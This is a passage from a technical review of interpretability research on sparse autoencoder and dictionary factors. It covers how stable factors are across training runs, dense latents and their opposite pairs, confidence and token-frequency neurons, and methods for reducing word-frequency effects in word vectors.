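Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial 32-dimensional vectors built from 100 known features, of which 80 could point in any direction and 20 were confined to one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25 per cent. Even so, the subspaces that different runs learned for the 20 were more alike than chance would predict. They present this as one way unstable factors can arise and don't claim that it explains all of them.

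In another experiment, they pooled the factors from many runs, kept the ones that came back most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from those. It reconstructed the vectors about as well as an ordinary SAE, but during training some factors moved to directions that came back less often. This suggests that less repeatable directions can help with reconstruction and are not always just noise.

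One could test whether a missing factor belongs to a shared subspace by finding its five nearest factors in each new dictionary and measuring how much of its squared length lies in the space they span. In the example with the plane, each of the two nearest factors captures only a quarter of the squared length on its own, but together they capture all of it. The number of neighbours has to stay small because a few hundred factors can span all 300 dimensions, and would then fully capture any direction. Running the same procedure on random directions gives a baseline.

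### Predicting stability from one run

Retraining a large SAE many times takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained three top-k SAEs with 8,192 factors each on the small model Pythia-70m. They called a factor stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs, and unstable if it had no such match in either. They left out factors with a match in only one.

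They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each factor:

- its activation density;
- its average activation when active;
- its crowding, meaning its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary;
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it;
- the length of the direction that detects it;
- the offset in its activation formula.

The success measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable factor above a random unstable one. Guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.869 with all six statistics, compared with 0.610 with density alone. Crowding was the best single predictor at 0.816, and removing density from the six made no difference.

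Crowded factors were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected every run to find the same isolated directions, and crowded regions to leave more freedom in which directions a run finds, as the plane does in the example.

Crowding might predict matching because both depend on how tightly a dictionary packs its factors. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps the angles between its factors but destroys any correspondence with the original. No pair then reached 0.7, so they labelled the factors with the closest matches as stable, keeping the same share as before. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing. They concluded that crowding's success with the real labels reflects genuine correspondence between the runs.

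But the rotation also moves the other dictionary's crowded regions, so it can't exclude the possibility that a crowded factor finds a match only because the other run has many factors in the same region. Comparing activations gives better evidence on this point. Stable factors and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest for the most crowded factors. Lim and colleagues therefore favour the view that crowded regions represent important concepts that every run has to cover, while isolated factors may be accidents of the random start.

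Measuring crowding is therefore a low-compute way to get a clue about an unclear factor, at least in a top-k SAE. The classifier worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models without retraining. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. Nobody has tried it on a dictionary of word vectors, where several of the six statistics would need substitutes.

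The low score for density seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that similarity between runs rose steadily with density. Similarity averaged 0.514 for factors active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million and 0.964 for those active on more than about 2.7 per cent. Lim and colleagues left out factors with fewer than 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million. This probably explains part of the difference, because it removes the range where Song and colleagues found the lowest similarity. The relation between density and similarity may also not be simple. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, the rarest factors were usually unique to one SAE and the most common appeared in all nine, but many unshared factors were denser than the shared ones.

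### Errors that every run repeats

A factor that comes back in every run can still be an artefact. If the word vectors contain a direction for frequency, as the experiments with shuffled text suggest, every dictionary trained on them may well learn it. A sampling rule shared by all the runs can also make the same factor come back, so testing for this requires changing the rule between runs as well as the seed. A new seed also wouldn't correct the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when too few factors are allowed to be active.

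Simulations with known features support retraining as a test. Choi and colleagues varied the number of features and how unevenly they occurred, and found a correlation of 0.90 between how well the runs agreed with one another and how well they recovered the true features. But their artificial vectors contained only true features, so no frequency effect could recur across runs, as one might with real word vectors.

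Disagreement between runs can also be misleading. Song and colleagues trained an SAE with twice as many factors as there were true features. Its factors had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to the factors from other runs. With so many extra factors, several slightly different ones could represent each feature, and each run ended up with a different selection.

Runs often also share the order of their training data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same text in the same order, so a factor that depends on that order would look stable. This could matter more for a dictionary like the 2019 one, where training may draw a rare word only once or not at all. Someone testing a rare-word factor should therefore change the random draws as well as the starting directions. If the factor comes back with new starting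 directions but disappears with new draws, it probably depends on which rare words training happened to draw.

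## Testing whether an unlabelled factor does something

Zhang and colleagues thought that a more careful reading would reveal the meaning of some of their unclear factors. In language models, researchers have since found functions for several kinds of factor whose word lists look meaningless, mostly by measuring something other than words.

### What a word list leaves out

A list of top words shows the tokens on which a factor is strongest, but not where those tokens appeared in the text, which token the model predicted next, or with what probability. A factor that marks the start of a sentence might have *The*, *In*, *However* and a few dozen unrelated names at the top of its list. A reader could easily mistake it for a mixture of meanings, or for a frequency factor, since many sentences open with common words.

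Reading whole passages doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues had a language model describe latent 7541 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five examples at a time. The descriptions were specific when all five examples came from the same text, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or trauma in children, but vague when each came from a different text, such as lists of related items. The latent seems to track a different subject in each text, so its strongest examples across many texts have no common theme.

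A collection of examples can also suggest a label that is too narrow. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature that seemed, from its top examples, to be specifically about making bombs. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, a username containing *bombayrocks* activated it about 15 per cent more strongly than any example in the collection.

### Retraining without the dense directions

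Many of the puzzling latents in language models are dense (active on more than 10 per cent of tokens). Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training creates these latents or whether they describe something already in the model's vectors. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed that subspace from every vector and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

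The new SAE learned almost no dense latents after the dense subspace was removed, but it still learned many after the comparison subspace was removed. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that dense latents describe something in the vectors, because a training fault that could occur with any data should have produced new ones. It doesn't show that the model uses what they describe, since an unused frequency direction left over from the model's training would give the same result. Dense latents also probably account for more of the variation in the vectors than the same number of sparse ones, so a stricter comparison would remove other directions with equal variation and check whether dense latents still form.

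An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that training with different random seeds recovered the same dense subspace but not the same individual dense latents. This is like the example of two runs that choose different axes for the same plane.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Most of the dense latents turned out to have a partner pointing almost exactly the other way. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent i:

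s_i = max over j of [sim(e_i, e_j) × sim(d_i, d_j)]

Here e and d are a latent's detecting and reconstructing directions, and sim is cosine similarity. If both similarities with some other latent are −0.96, the score is 0.92. Two near-copies would also score highly, but the SAEs contained none. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in two types of SAE.

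An SAE uses a pair like this to represent a quantity that varies along one direction and can be positive or negative. An ordinary SAE has no negative activations, so it needs one latent for the positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, for the negative ones. A value of −3 then appears as an activation of 3 on the second latent. The two latents are never active together, and neither has to be active on more than about half of the tokens. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this limit and reports that the pairs disappear when the SAE can have negative activations.

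*AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE of that kind. It keeps the largest activations regardless of sign, so one latent can cover both ends of a contrast. It outperformed two standard types in tests on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed vectors less well than an ordinary top-k SAE on Pythia-160M and on an image model, possibly because of differences in training.

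The first step with an unclear dense factor is to look for its opposite, because one can be much harder to interpret without the other. If there is an opposite, the two factors' word lists describe the two ends of a single axis, and the value on that axis is one factor's activation minus the other's.

Activations in the 2019 dictionary can't be negative either, so some of its unclear factors for frequent words and for rare words may be the two halves of one frequency axis. Zhang and colleagues don't report the angles between these factors, but in a new dictionary, a cosine similarity near −1 between two such factors would suggest a single axis.

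### What the dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues then looked for latents with a recognisable function in the published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the ones they could explain into six classes, with an automatic test for each class.

| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Beyond ±0.4 |
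| Context | Share of the changes after steering that go in the intended direction | Above 75% |
| Entropy | Share of the detecting direction that lies in ten directions with little direct effect on the output | Above 0.2 |
| Initial letter | Share of the 100 most promoted (or most suppressed) tokens that begin with the same character | At least 90% |
| Part of speech | AUROC for predicting from the word class whether the latent is active | Above 0.75 |
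| First principal component | Cosine similarity with that component | Above 0.75 |

To find latents that track position in a text, the researchers used 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They measured the projection of the model's vector onto each latent's direction rather than the latent's activation, because the direction might carry information about position even where the latent is inactive. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10, and latents that track the distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted artificially, so it probably responds to real paragraph boundaries. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together.

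Some latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and the subject they respond to changes from one text to the next. In one text, latent 7541 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of the two was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

To test whether such a pair of latents affects what the model writes, the researchers had Gemma continue a text three times: normally, with one latent strengthened, and with the other strengthened. A second language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled. For several pairs, more than 75 per cent of the changes went in the intended direction, compared with about half for random changes. For the 11 pairs that scored best, the judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with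 passages from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when the passages came from other texts.

The steering results are good evidence that these directions affect the output. The claim that they represent whatever subject is current is less certain. A latent with one very general meaning, such as background information rather than the main event, might produce the same pattern, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

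**Entropy.** Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. A language model rescales its final vector to a standard length, then multiplies it by a matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token. Some directions have almost no direct effect on these scores, but a large component in one of them makes the vector's other components smaller after rescaling.

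For example, suppose the useful part of the vector has length 3 and gives token A a lead of 3 points over token B. If these are the only two tokens, A has a probability of 95 per cent. Now add a component of length 4 in a direction that doesn't affect the scores. The vector's length rises to 5, and rescaling it to 3 reduces the lead to 1.8 points, which lowers A's probability to 86 per cent. The model still predicts A, but with less confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues had already found single neurons that work this way in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

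In layer 25, about 0.4 per cent of latents passed the test for this class, but they made up 40 per cent of the dense latents. Their word lists are hard to interpret, and they mostly promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Removing some of these latents changed the model's entropy much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, which supports the proposed mechanism. Removing other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy, so passing the test doesn't show that a latent regulates confidence.

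The comparison with random latents is weaker than it looks. Layer 25 has roughly 105 dense latents out of about 16,000, so a random sample of 50 would most likely contain none. A latent active on a third of all tokens can change the average entropy far more than one active on a thousandth of them. The fixed-rescaling experiment avoids this problem because it compares a latent with itself.

**Initial letter.** These latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter. Of the 100 tokens that latent 15287 affects most, 98 begin with *R*. These are candidates for the next token, so the latent can be active on words without an *R*. Layer 25 has 114 such latents, of which 21 are dense, about 20 per cent of the layer's dense latents.

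**Part of speech.** In the early layers, many dense latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the remaining words, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The researchers measured this on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with grammatical labels. Narrower categories, such as verbs alone, predicted the latents less well. Word frequency could explain part of this result, and the matched comparison proposed for Axis 57 would help test that here too.

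One pair of opposite latents usually lies close to the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation in the vectors. Knowing where these latents point does not explain what they do, and most of them have no obvious interpretation. The leading components followed word frequency in the word vectors that Valentini and colleagues studied, so it would be worth checking whether this component does too.

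### How much remains unexplained

Together, these classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy sums of sparse features, and know of no reliable way to tell those from latents that represent one dense feature. They also warn that a dense latent may mix several real signals. Dense signals are active together so often that an SAE can reconstruct them as well from latents that mix them as from latents that separate them, and sparsity puts little pressure on it to separate them.

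The cut-offs are round numbers chosen for illustration, a few latents pass two tests, and most of the evidence comes from one model. The title *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* is therefore stronger than the paper's results, which show that some dense latents have functions and that most represent something in the vectors.

Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic reached a similar rate with a transcoder, a kind of dictionary that predicts what parts of the model compute, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vectors themselves. They examined the ten densest of the transcoder's 30 million features and found plausible interpretations for six, including features for commas, line breaks and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. They suspect that all ten have an interpretable role, because a transcoder with so many features could have split the dense ones into narrower parts but didn't.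 They found no opposite pairs, so the lack of a partner isn't a reason to be suspicious of a dense feature in a transcoder.

### The case for removing dense latents

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated dense latents as a defect to fix. They used JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and is inactive below it. The usual training penalty for these SAEs counts how many latents are active on each token, so it controls the average density but not how unevenly density is spread across latents.

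Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents. If each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, an average of one latent is active per token. The average is also one if a single latent is active on 50.5 per cent of tokens and the other 99 are each active on 0.5 per cent. The usual penalty is the same for both dictionaries, so a dense latent will form whenever it helps with reconstruction.

Their alternative penalises each latent in proportion to

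f + f²/f₀

where f is its density and f₀ sets the point at which the squared part takes over. With f₀ at 10 per cent, a latent active on 1 per cent of tokens pays only a tenth more than before, while one active on half of them pays six times as much. The total penalty for the uneven dictionary in the example is now more than three times that of the even one.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the very dense latents and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same average number of active latents, but still compared favourably with two other types of SAE.

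To judge the effect on interpretability, they weighted each latent's label score by its density, or how often it activates. Without this weighting, a dictionary could score well by having thousands of clear but rarely active latents, even if a few dense, unreadable ones accounted for most of the reconstruction. The new penalty tended to score better than the old one on the weighted average, but the unweighted average showed no clear pattern.

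These scores don't show whether dense latents should be removed. Position and confidence are hard to describe from text examples, so a latent that represents either would score badly even if the model depends on it. Smith and colleagues raise this doubt and also suggest that the penalty may just split one unreadable dense latent into several unreadable sparser ones. They did not test the new SAEs on tasks such as steering.

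A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the section of the researchers' post about the penalty, objected that dense latents might be the axes of a real dense subspace. In that case, splitting them would raise the label scores but make the dictionary a worse match for the model's own features. The researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible" and presented the method as a proof of concept. Sun and colleagues make a similar objection and recommend SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense signals.

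Google DeepMind used a frequency penalty in its next public set of SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent above 10 per cent density in SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. They evaluated reconstruction, density and label scores, but not where the information from the missing dense latents went. The absence of dense latents in these SAEs therefore doesn't show that Gemma 3 has no dense signals.

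The two positions can be reconciled, because a direction can be present in the model's vectors while the training penalty determines whether one dense latent or several sparser ones represent it. The number of dense latents also depends on the type of SAE. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) found more latents above 10 per cent density in JumpReLU and top-k SAEs than in Gated SAEs. That number is therefore weak evidence about the model, and removing dense latents from the dictionary doesn't remove the direction from the model's vectors.

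### Neurons that use word frequency

None of the six classes is for word frequency, but representing it could help a language model predict text. When the context gives few clues about the next token, a sensible guess follows the overall token frequencies, so that *the* is likely and *litoria* is not. Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia-410M's prediction was, the closer its probabilities were to the token frequencies in its training text.

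They then looked for neurons in the last layer that control this. The first step was to describe frequency as a direction among the output scores, with one entry per token:

v_i = log p_i − average of log p

where p_i is the frequency of token i. Adding a multiple c of this direction to the scores favours common tokens in a regular way. If one token is 100 times as frequent as another, adding 0.5v multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 100^0.5, or 10. Subtracting 0.5v divides it by 10.

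Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss. They then repeated the calculation but restored the scores' original component along v. If a neuron works mainly through token frequency, restoring this component should remove most of its effect on the loss. The effect was much smaller for five selected neurons, which they called token frequency neurons. They also found some in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B. They picked the five for this property, so the result shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

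One of them, neuron 417 in layer 23, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet a higher activation brings the model's probabilities closer to the overall token frequencies. This happens because the model predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, so lowering their probabilities brings them closer to that frequency. A reader who saw only the promoted tokens would probably have called this a rare-word neuron and missed its effect on confidence.

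Later papers looked at neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) found that a small group of unusually influential neurons forms during training, and that some promote rare tokens while others suppress them. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) found that predicting rare tokens depended on a set of highly influential neurons, and that common tokens had no such set. These neurons were scattered through the layer, and their input did not come from any particular attention heads. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) left out the rarest tokens because they gave inconsistent results, a problem also known from the study of word vectors.

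A factor could also follow frequency because the model handles rare tokens badly, even if no later layer uses the factor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models are worse at copying rare tokens, although copying is the same task for any token, and better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in training. Unlike correlations, interventions like those of Stolfo and colleagues can show whether later layers use the factor.

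In a language model, a frequency factor can be a real signal even if it has no word meaning. The direct evidence so far is for neurons. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues couldn't explain may do the same thing as those neurons, and comparing v with what each latent adds to the output scores would be a quick way to look for them.

### Why this doesn't carry over to word vectors

A GloVe vector is a fixed entry in a table. It has no position in a sentence, so a factor can't represent distance from a full stop, and no later layer uses it, so a factor can't lower the model's confidence. Factors in a dictionary like Zhang and colleagues' therefore can't have most of the functions found for dense latents. They could still represent part of speech or initial letter, since both can be properties of a word type, but GloVe could learn about letters only indirectly because it has no access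 to spelling.

Word vectors do have one task, predicting the counts or neighbours they were trained on. We could remove a factor from all the vectors and measure how much worse they fit GloVe's co-occurrence table. Removing a frequency factor might well worsen the fit. But the factor may only be correcting the dot products for a poor fit elsewhere, as could happen when the table leaves out pairs that never occur. A worse fit would show that the factor helps GloVe fit its data, but not that it represents something about language.

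### Three tests, from cheapest to most demanding

**One test is to correlate the factor with variables other than words.** Useful variables include the distances from the start of the text, the last full stop and the last line break, as well as part of speech, output entropy and token frequency. Frequency should be measured both for the current token and as the average log frequency of the tokens the model predicts next. A factor that correlates only with the predicted tokens' frequency is probably preparing the output. If the factor has an opposite partner, the correlation should use the difference between their activations. The cut-offs of Sun and colleagues are a reasonable start, but other factors of similar density are a better baseline.

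Multiplying the factor's direction by the unembedding gives its **direct contribution to the score of every token**. The 100 tokens with the highest contributions and the 100 with the lowest may share a first letter, an ending or a topic. The correlation between all the contributions and v shows whether the factor favours common or rare tokens. Random directions are an essential baseline because the unembedding may itself treat common and rare tokens differently. The test is most reliable near the end of the model because later layers can change or cancel an early factor's contribution. It also misses factors that work through rescaling, so a separate check is needed of how much of the factor lies in directions with little effect on the scores.

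One test is to remove the factor and compare the effect with that of removing control factors of equal density. Setting the activation to its average is usually better than setting it to zero. If a dense factor is normally close to 4, setting it to zero shifts almost every vector by about 4, which may disturb the model whether or not the factor has a function. If the factor has an opposite partner, both should be removed at the same time.

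The measurements should include entropy and the absolute change in loss on each token, because increases and decreases in loss can cancel in the average. If removing a factor raises the loss by 0.9 on a tenth of the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, the average change is zero but the average absolute change is 0.18. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 small that makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

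The controls should be latents with similar density and a similar average contribution to the vectors. They don't need clear meanings, so finding enough of them is easier than it was for the frequency comparison. Random directions that vary by the same amount are a useful second control because they show how much any disturbance of that size affects the model.

Matching on density can hide a real difference, as it did for Jedryszek and Crook. Their broader sample showed a link between stability and interpretability, but partly because latents for single amino acids were both stable and interpretable by construction. The factor's effect is therefore worth reporting alongside those of both the matched controls and the whole dictionary.

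If removing the factor has a clear effect, repeating the removal with one route held fixed can show how the factor works. Holding the rescaling fixed tests for an effect on confidence, and restoring the component along v tests for an effect through token frequency. If removing the factor has no effect, other latents may be carrying the same information. Removing the nearby dense latents along with it is a fairer test, though any effect then has to be attributed to the whole group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that factors that rarely come back after retraining have weak effects on average, so a null result is less surprising for such a factor.

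## Reducing frequency effects and checking what is lost

A factor that follows word frequency doesn't always need correcting. If only one factor does, it is simplest to label it "frequency" and continue interpreting the others. A correction makes more sense when frequency affects many factors or hides a meaning that someone wants to study. It can change the finished word vectors, the training of the vectors, or the training of the dictionary.

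No study has counted unclear factors before and after applying any of these corrections. The evidence for the corrections comes from other tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

### Removing the leading components

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that word vectors share a large common component. In a GloVe set of 2.2 million words, the vectors had an average length of 8.30, and their mean vector had a length of 3.15. If the words pointed in unrelated directions, the mean vector would be close to zero. Much of the remaining variation lay in a few directions. When Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their first two principal components, a word's position visibly depended on its frequency.

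Their correction has three steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word vector.
2. Find the principal components of the result.
3. Remove each vector's component along the first D of them.

As a rule of thumb, the number of components to remove, D, is the number of dimensions divided by 100. For 300-dimensional vectors, Mu and Viswanath removed two components from GloVe and three from word2vec.

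Suppose four words have two-dimensional vectors. The first number mostly reflects frequency, and the second is positive for medicine and negative for law.

| Word | Original | Average subtracted | First component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *doctor* | (6, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *court* | (6, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| *anaesthetist* | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *bailiff* | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

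In the original vectors, *doctor* has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with both *court* and *anaesthetist*. Subtracting the average makes frequency more prominent and changes the similarity to 0.6 with *court* and −0.6 with *anaesthetist*. Removing the first component leaves only the difference between medicine and law.

On seven tests that compare the vectors with human ratings of word similarity, the correction raised the average score by 2.4 points for GloVe and 1.0 for word2vec. GloVe gained most on a test of rare words, where its score rose from 46.4 to 52.0. The only score that fell was GloVe's on a small test of 65 word pairs, from 77.0 to 74.4. Scores on sentence similarity improved more, from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, while scores on analogy questions hardly changed.

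Subtracting the average could also help a dictionary like that of Zhang and colleagues because their equation has no offset, so the factors have to reconstruct whatever all the words share. In the GloVe set above, the shared vector is about six times as long as their activation threshold of 0.5. Some of their weak, widespread factors may be pieces of it. To test this, one could subtract the average, refit the dictionary and check whether those factors disappear. An ordinary SAE already has an offset that can absorb the average.

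### What the leading components contain

The argument for removing these components depends on frequency having little to do with meaning. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) restates this premise, calling word frequencies "arguably unrelated to lexical semantics". That claim is too strong, given the evidence that words for the same meaning have related frequencies across languages. The procedure also chooses directions by how much the vectors vary along them, not by how closely those directions follow frequency. If the first number in the example also separated verbs from nouns, the correction would have removed that distinction too.

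*Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) looked at the word vectors inside a Czech-to-English translation model. Their first principal component correlated strongly with whether a word was a noun and, in the opposite direction, with whether it was a verb.

In GloVe, grammatical information seems to be more spread out across components. Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, tested each of the 300 principal components separately on two tasks about sentence structure. Scores showed no trend from the components with the most variation to those with the least, and the best component for each task was among the 100 with the least variation. Removing two components would therefore remove little of this kind of information on average, though it could still remove a particular distinction, such as the one between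 nouns and verbs.

The two groups disagree about the effect on practical tasks. Raunak and colleagues report that the correction lowers performance in sentence classification and machine translation. Mu and Viswanath found improvements in 34 of 40 text classification comparisons, but they tried several values of D and reported the best result, which favours the corrected vectors. The benefit is clearest for similarity judgements, which are weak evidence of whether a dictionary keeps its grammatical factors.

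A more cautious correction would remove only the frequency direction found by splitting words into common and rare copies. This direction should contain less grammatical information than a principal component.

### Weighting by frequency as a correction

In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues recommend weighting words by frequency when averaging their vectors. A table of word vectors has one row per word type, so a plain average counts *the* and *scintillation* equally. They argue that the average should instead reflect how much more often *the* appears in running text.

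Their method first subtracts the weighted average

μ = Σ p(w) w

where p(w) is the word's share of all tokens and w is its vector. It then computes the weighted covariance

C = Σ p(w) (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ

which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations are related. Finally, it rotates the vectors to the principal directions of C and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This last step is called whitening. Afterwards, all directions vary equally and without correlation, as measured over running text.

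Giving common words more weight has opposite effects in whitening and dictionary training. Dictionary training puts more emphasis on reconstructing those words, whereas whitening subtracts more of what they have in common. After whitening, common words therefore end up near the centre with short vectors, and rare words end up further out with long ones.

In the four-word example, suppose *doctor* and *court* each make up 45 per cent of the text and the two rare words 5 per cent each. The weighted average is (5.6, 0), compared with a plain average of (4, 0). After whitening, *doctor* is at (0.33, 1) and *anaesthetist* at (−3, 1), so the rare word's vector is three times as long as the common word's.

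This is useful when a sentence vector is the sum of its word vectors, because an informative word like *isotropy* should count for more than *the*. The table shows correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, on STS-B, a standard test of sentence similarity.

| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Subtract plain average | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Subtract weighted average | 52.3 | 58.8 |
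| Plain whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Weighted whitening | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| All-but-the-Top | 54.3 | 57.0 |

Weighted whitening loses its advantage on single words. On two tests of word similarity, it scored 80.9 and 84.0 with GloVe, while plain whitening scored 82.3 and 84.4. These tests use only the directions of the vectors, so giving rare words longer vectors can't improve the scores. Yokoi and colleagues consider such tests unrepresentative of natural language, but they are relevant to a dictionary of word vectors because it also describes single words.

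Both kinds of whitening leave frequency in the vectors and only stop it from varying more than everything else. In the example, *anaesthetist* and *bailiff* have a similarity of 0.8 after weighted whitening, although one is medical and the other legal. Their long vectors would also pass a fixed activation threshold more easily, so a factor for rare words could become stronger. Plain whitening has a similar limit, since Oyama and colleagues still found Axis 57 using independent component analysis, which starts with this step.

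Whitening can also amplify noise. It gives directions in which the vectors hardly vary the same influence as all the others, and some of these directions may contain little information. Yokoi and colleagues warn about this, and add that the vectors of rare words are often far from converged even after long training. A dictionary fitted to whitened vectors might therefore have more unclear factors than one fitted to the original vectors.

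An SAE usually doesn't require a choice between the two averages, because a plain average over vectors from running text is already weighted by word frequency. When Yokoi and colleagues reweighted BERT's vectors so that every word type counted equally, whitening scored 60.5 on the same sentence test, compared with 64.9 without reweighting.

### Rarity and specificity

Corrections that suppress the effect of rarity can also remove information about how specific a word or factor is. Search engines have long given rare words more weight because a word like *isotropy* narrows a search more than a word like *the*.

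*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) applies the same idea to SAE factors, giving more weight to rarely active ones when matching mathematical statements across formal languages such as Lean 4 and HOL Light. Without that weighting, the factors did worse than the language model's ordinary vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons and were at most 0.012 ahead in the other three. A random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than the ordinary vectors on every task, so the weighting alone wasn't enough either.

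Rarity here means low activation density, not low word frequency. Still, a correction that removed rare factors or made them as active as the others could lose what makes them useful for matching.

### Training vectors that hide frequency

In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) tried to keep frequency out of the vectors from the start. They called the most frequent 20 per cent of the vocabulary popular and the rest rare. In vectors from word2vec and from a translation model, more than 90 per cent of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 85 per cent. This is less striking given that 80 per cent of the vocabulary counts as rare.

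Individual cases are better evidence. The nearest neighbours of *peking* included *quickest* and *multicellular*, while *beijing* ranked 30,938th. Gong and colleagues suggest that the vectors of rare words stay close to their starting points because training updates them less often. On average, the vectors of popular words moved about twice as far as those of rare words.

Their remedy trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the vectors. It looks at a word's vector and estimates the probability f(w) that the word is rare. Its loss is

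L_D = average of log f(w) over popular words + average of log(1 − f(w)) over rare words

which is lower when its guesses are better. The vectors and the main model are trained to minimise

L_task − λL_D

where L_task is the ordinary loss for the task, such as predicting neighbouring words, and λ is 0.1. The discriminator tries to lower L_D, while the vectors change to raise it.

If the discriminator gives every word a probability of 0.5, L_D is −1.39. If it gives popular words 0.1 and rare words 0.9, L_D is −4.61. With λ at 0.1, the total loss is about 0.32 higher in the second case than in the first, so training will hide frequency only where doing so raises the task loss by less than that.

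Scores on the rare-word similarity test rose from 52.7 to 58.1, and two other word similarity tests improved by about 3 points each. Gains in text classification, language modelling and translation were smaller. For example, the English-to-German translation score rose from 27.3 to 28.4 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations.

Gong and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative in the translation model, dividing each word's loss by its frequency, and the same score fell to 26.0. This shows that weighting words equally can make a model substantially worse, though not that it would harm a dictionary.

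FRAGE could remove grammatical information as well as frequency information. Function words are nearly all popular, so the discriminator can use any sign that a word is a function word to classify it as popular, and training then pushes the vectors to lose that sign. The task loss counteracts this, because a model needs function words to be distinct, but nothing guarantees the right balance. Gong and colleagues note that over 30 per cent of their rare words are other grammatical forms of popular words, so FRAGE could also remove differences between grammatical forms.

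Some frequency information could also survive. The discriminator only separates the most frequent 20 per cent of words from the rest, so the vectors can still distinguish the top 100 words from the next 10,000. Schnabel and colleagues found that the direction separating rare from common words changed with the cutoff. A fair test would be to train new classifiers on the finished vectors with several cutoffs. The method also requires training new vectors, so it can't correct a downloaded set.

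### Balancing words and balancing factors

Corrections during dictionary training can balance word frequency or factor use. Square-root sampling and the weighting that Yun and colleagues used balance word frequency by changing how much each word's errors count. Penalties on dense latents balance factor use by changing how often each factor is active, whatever words it responds to.

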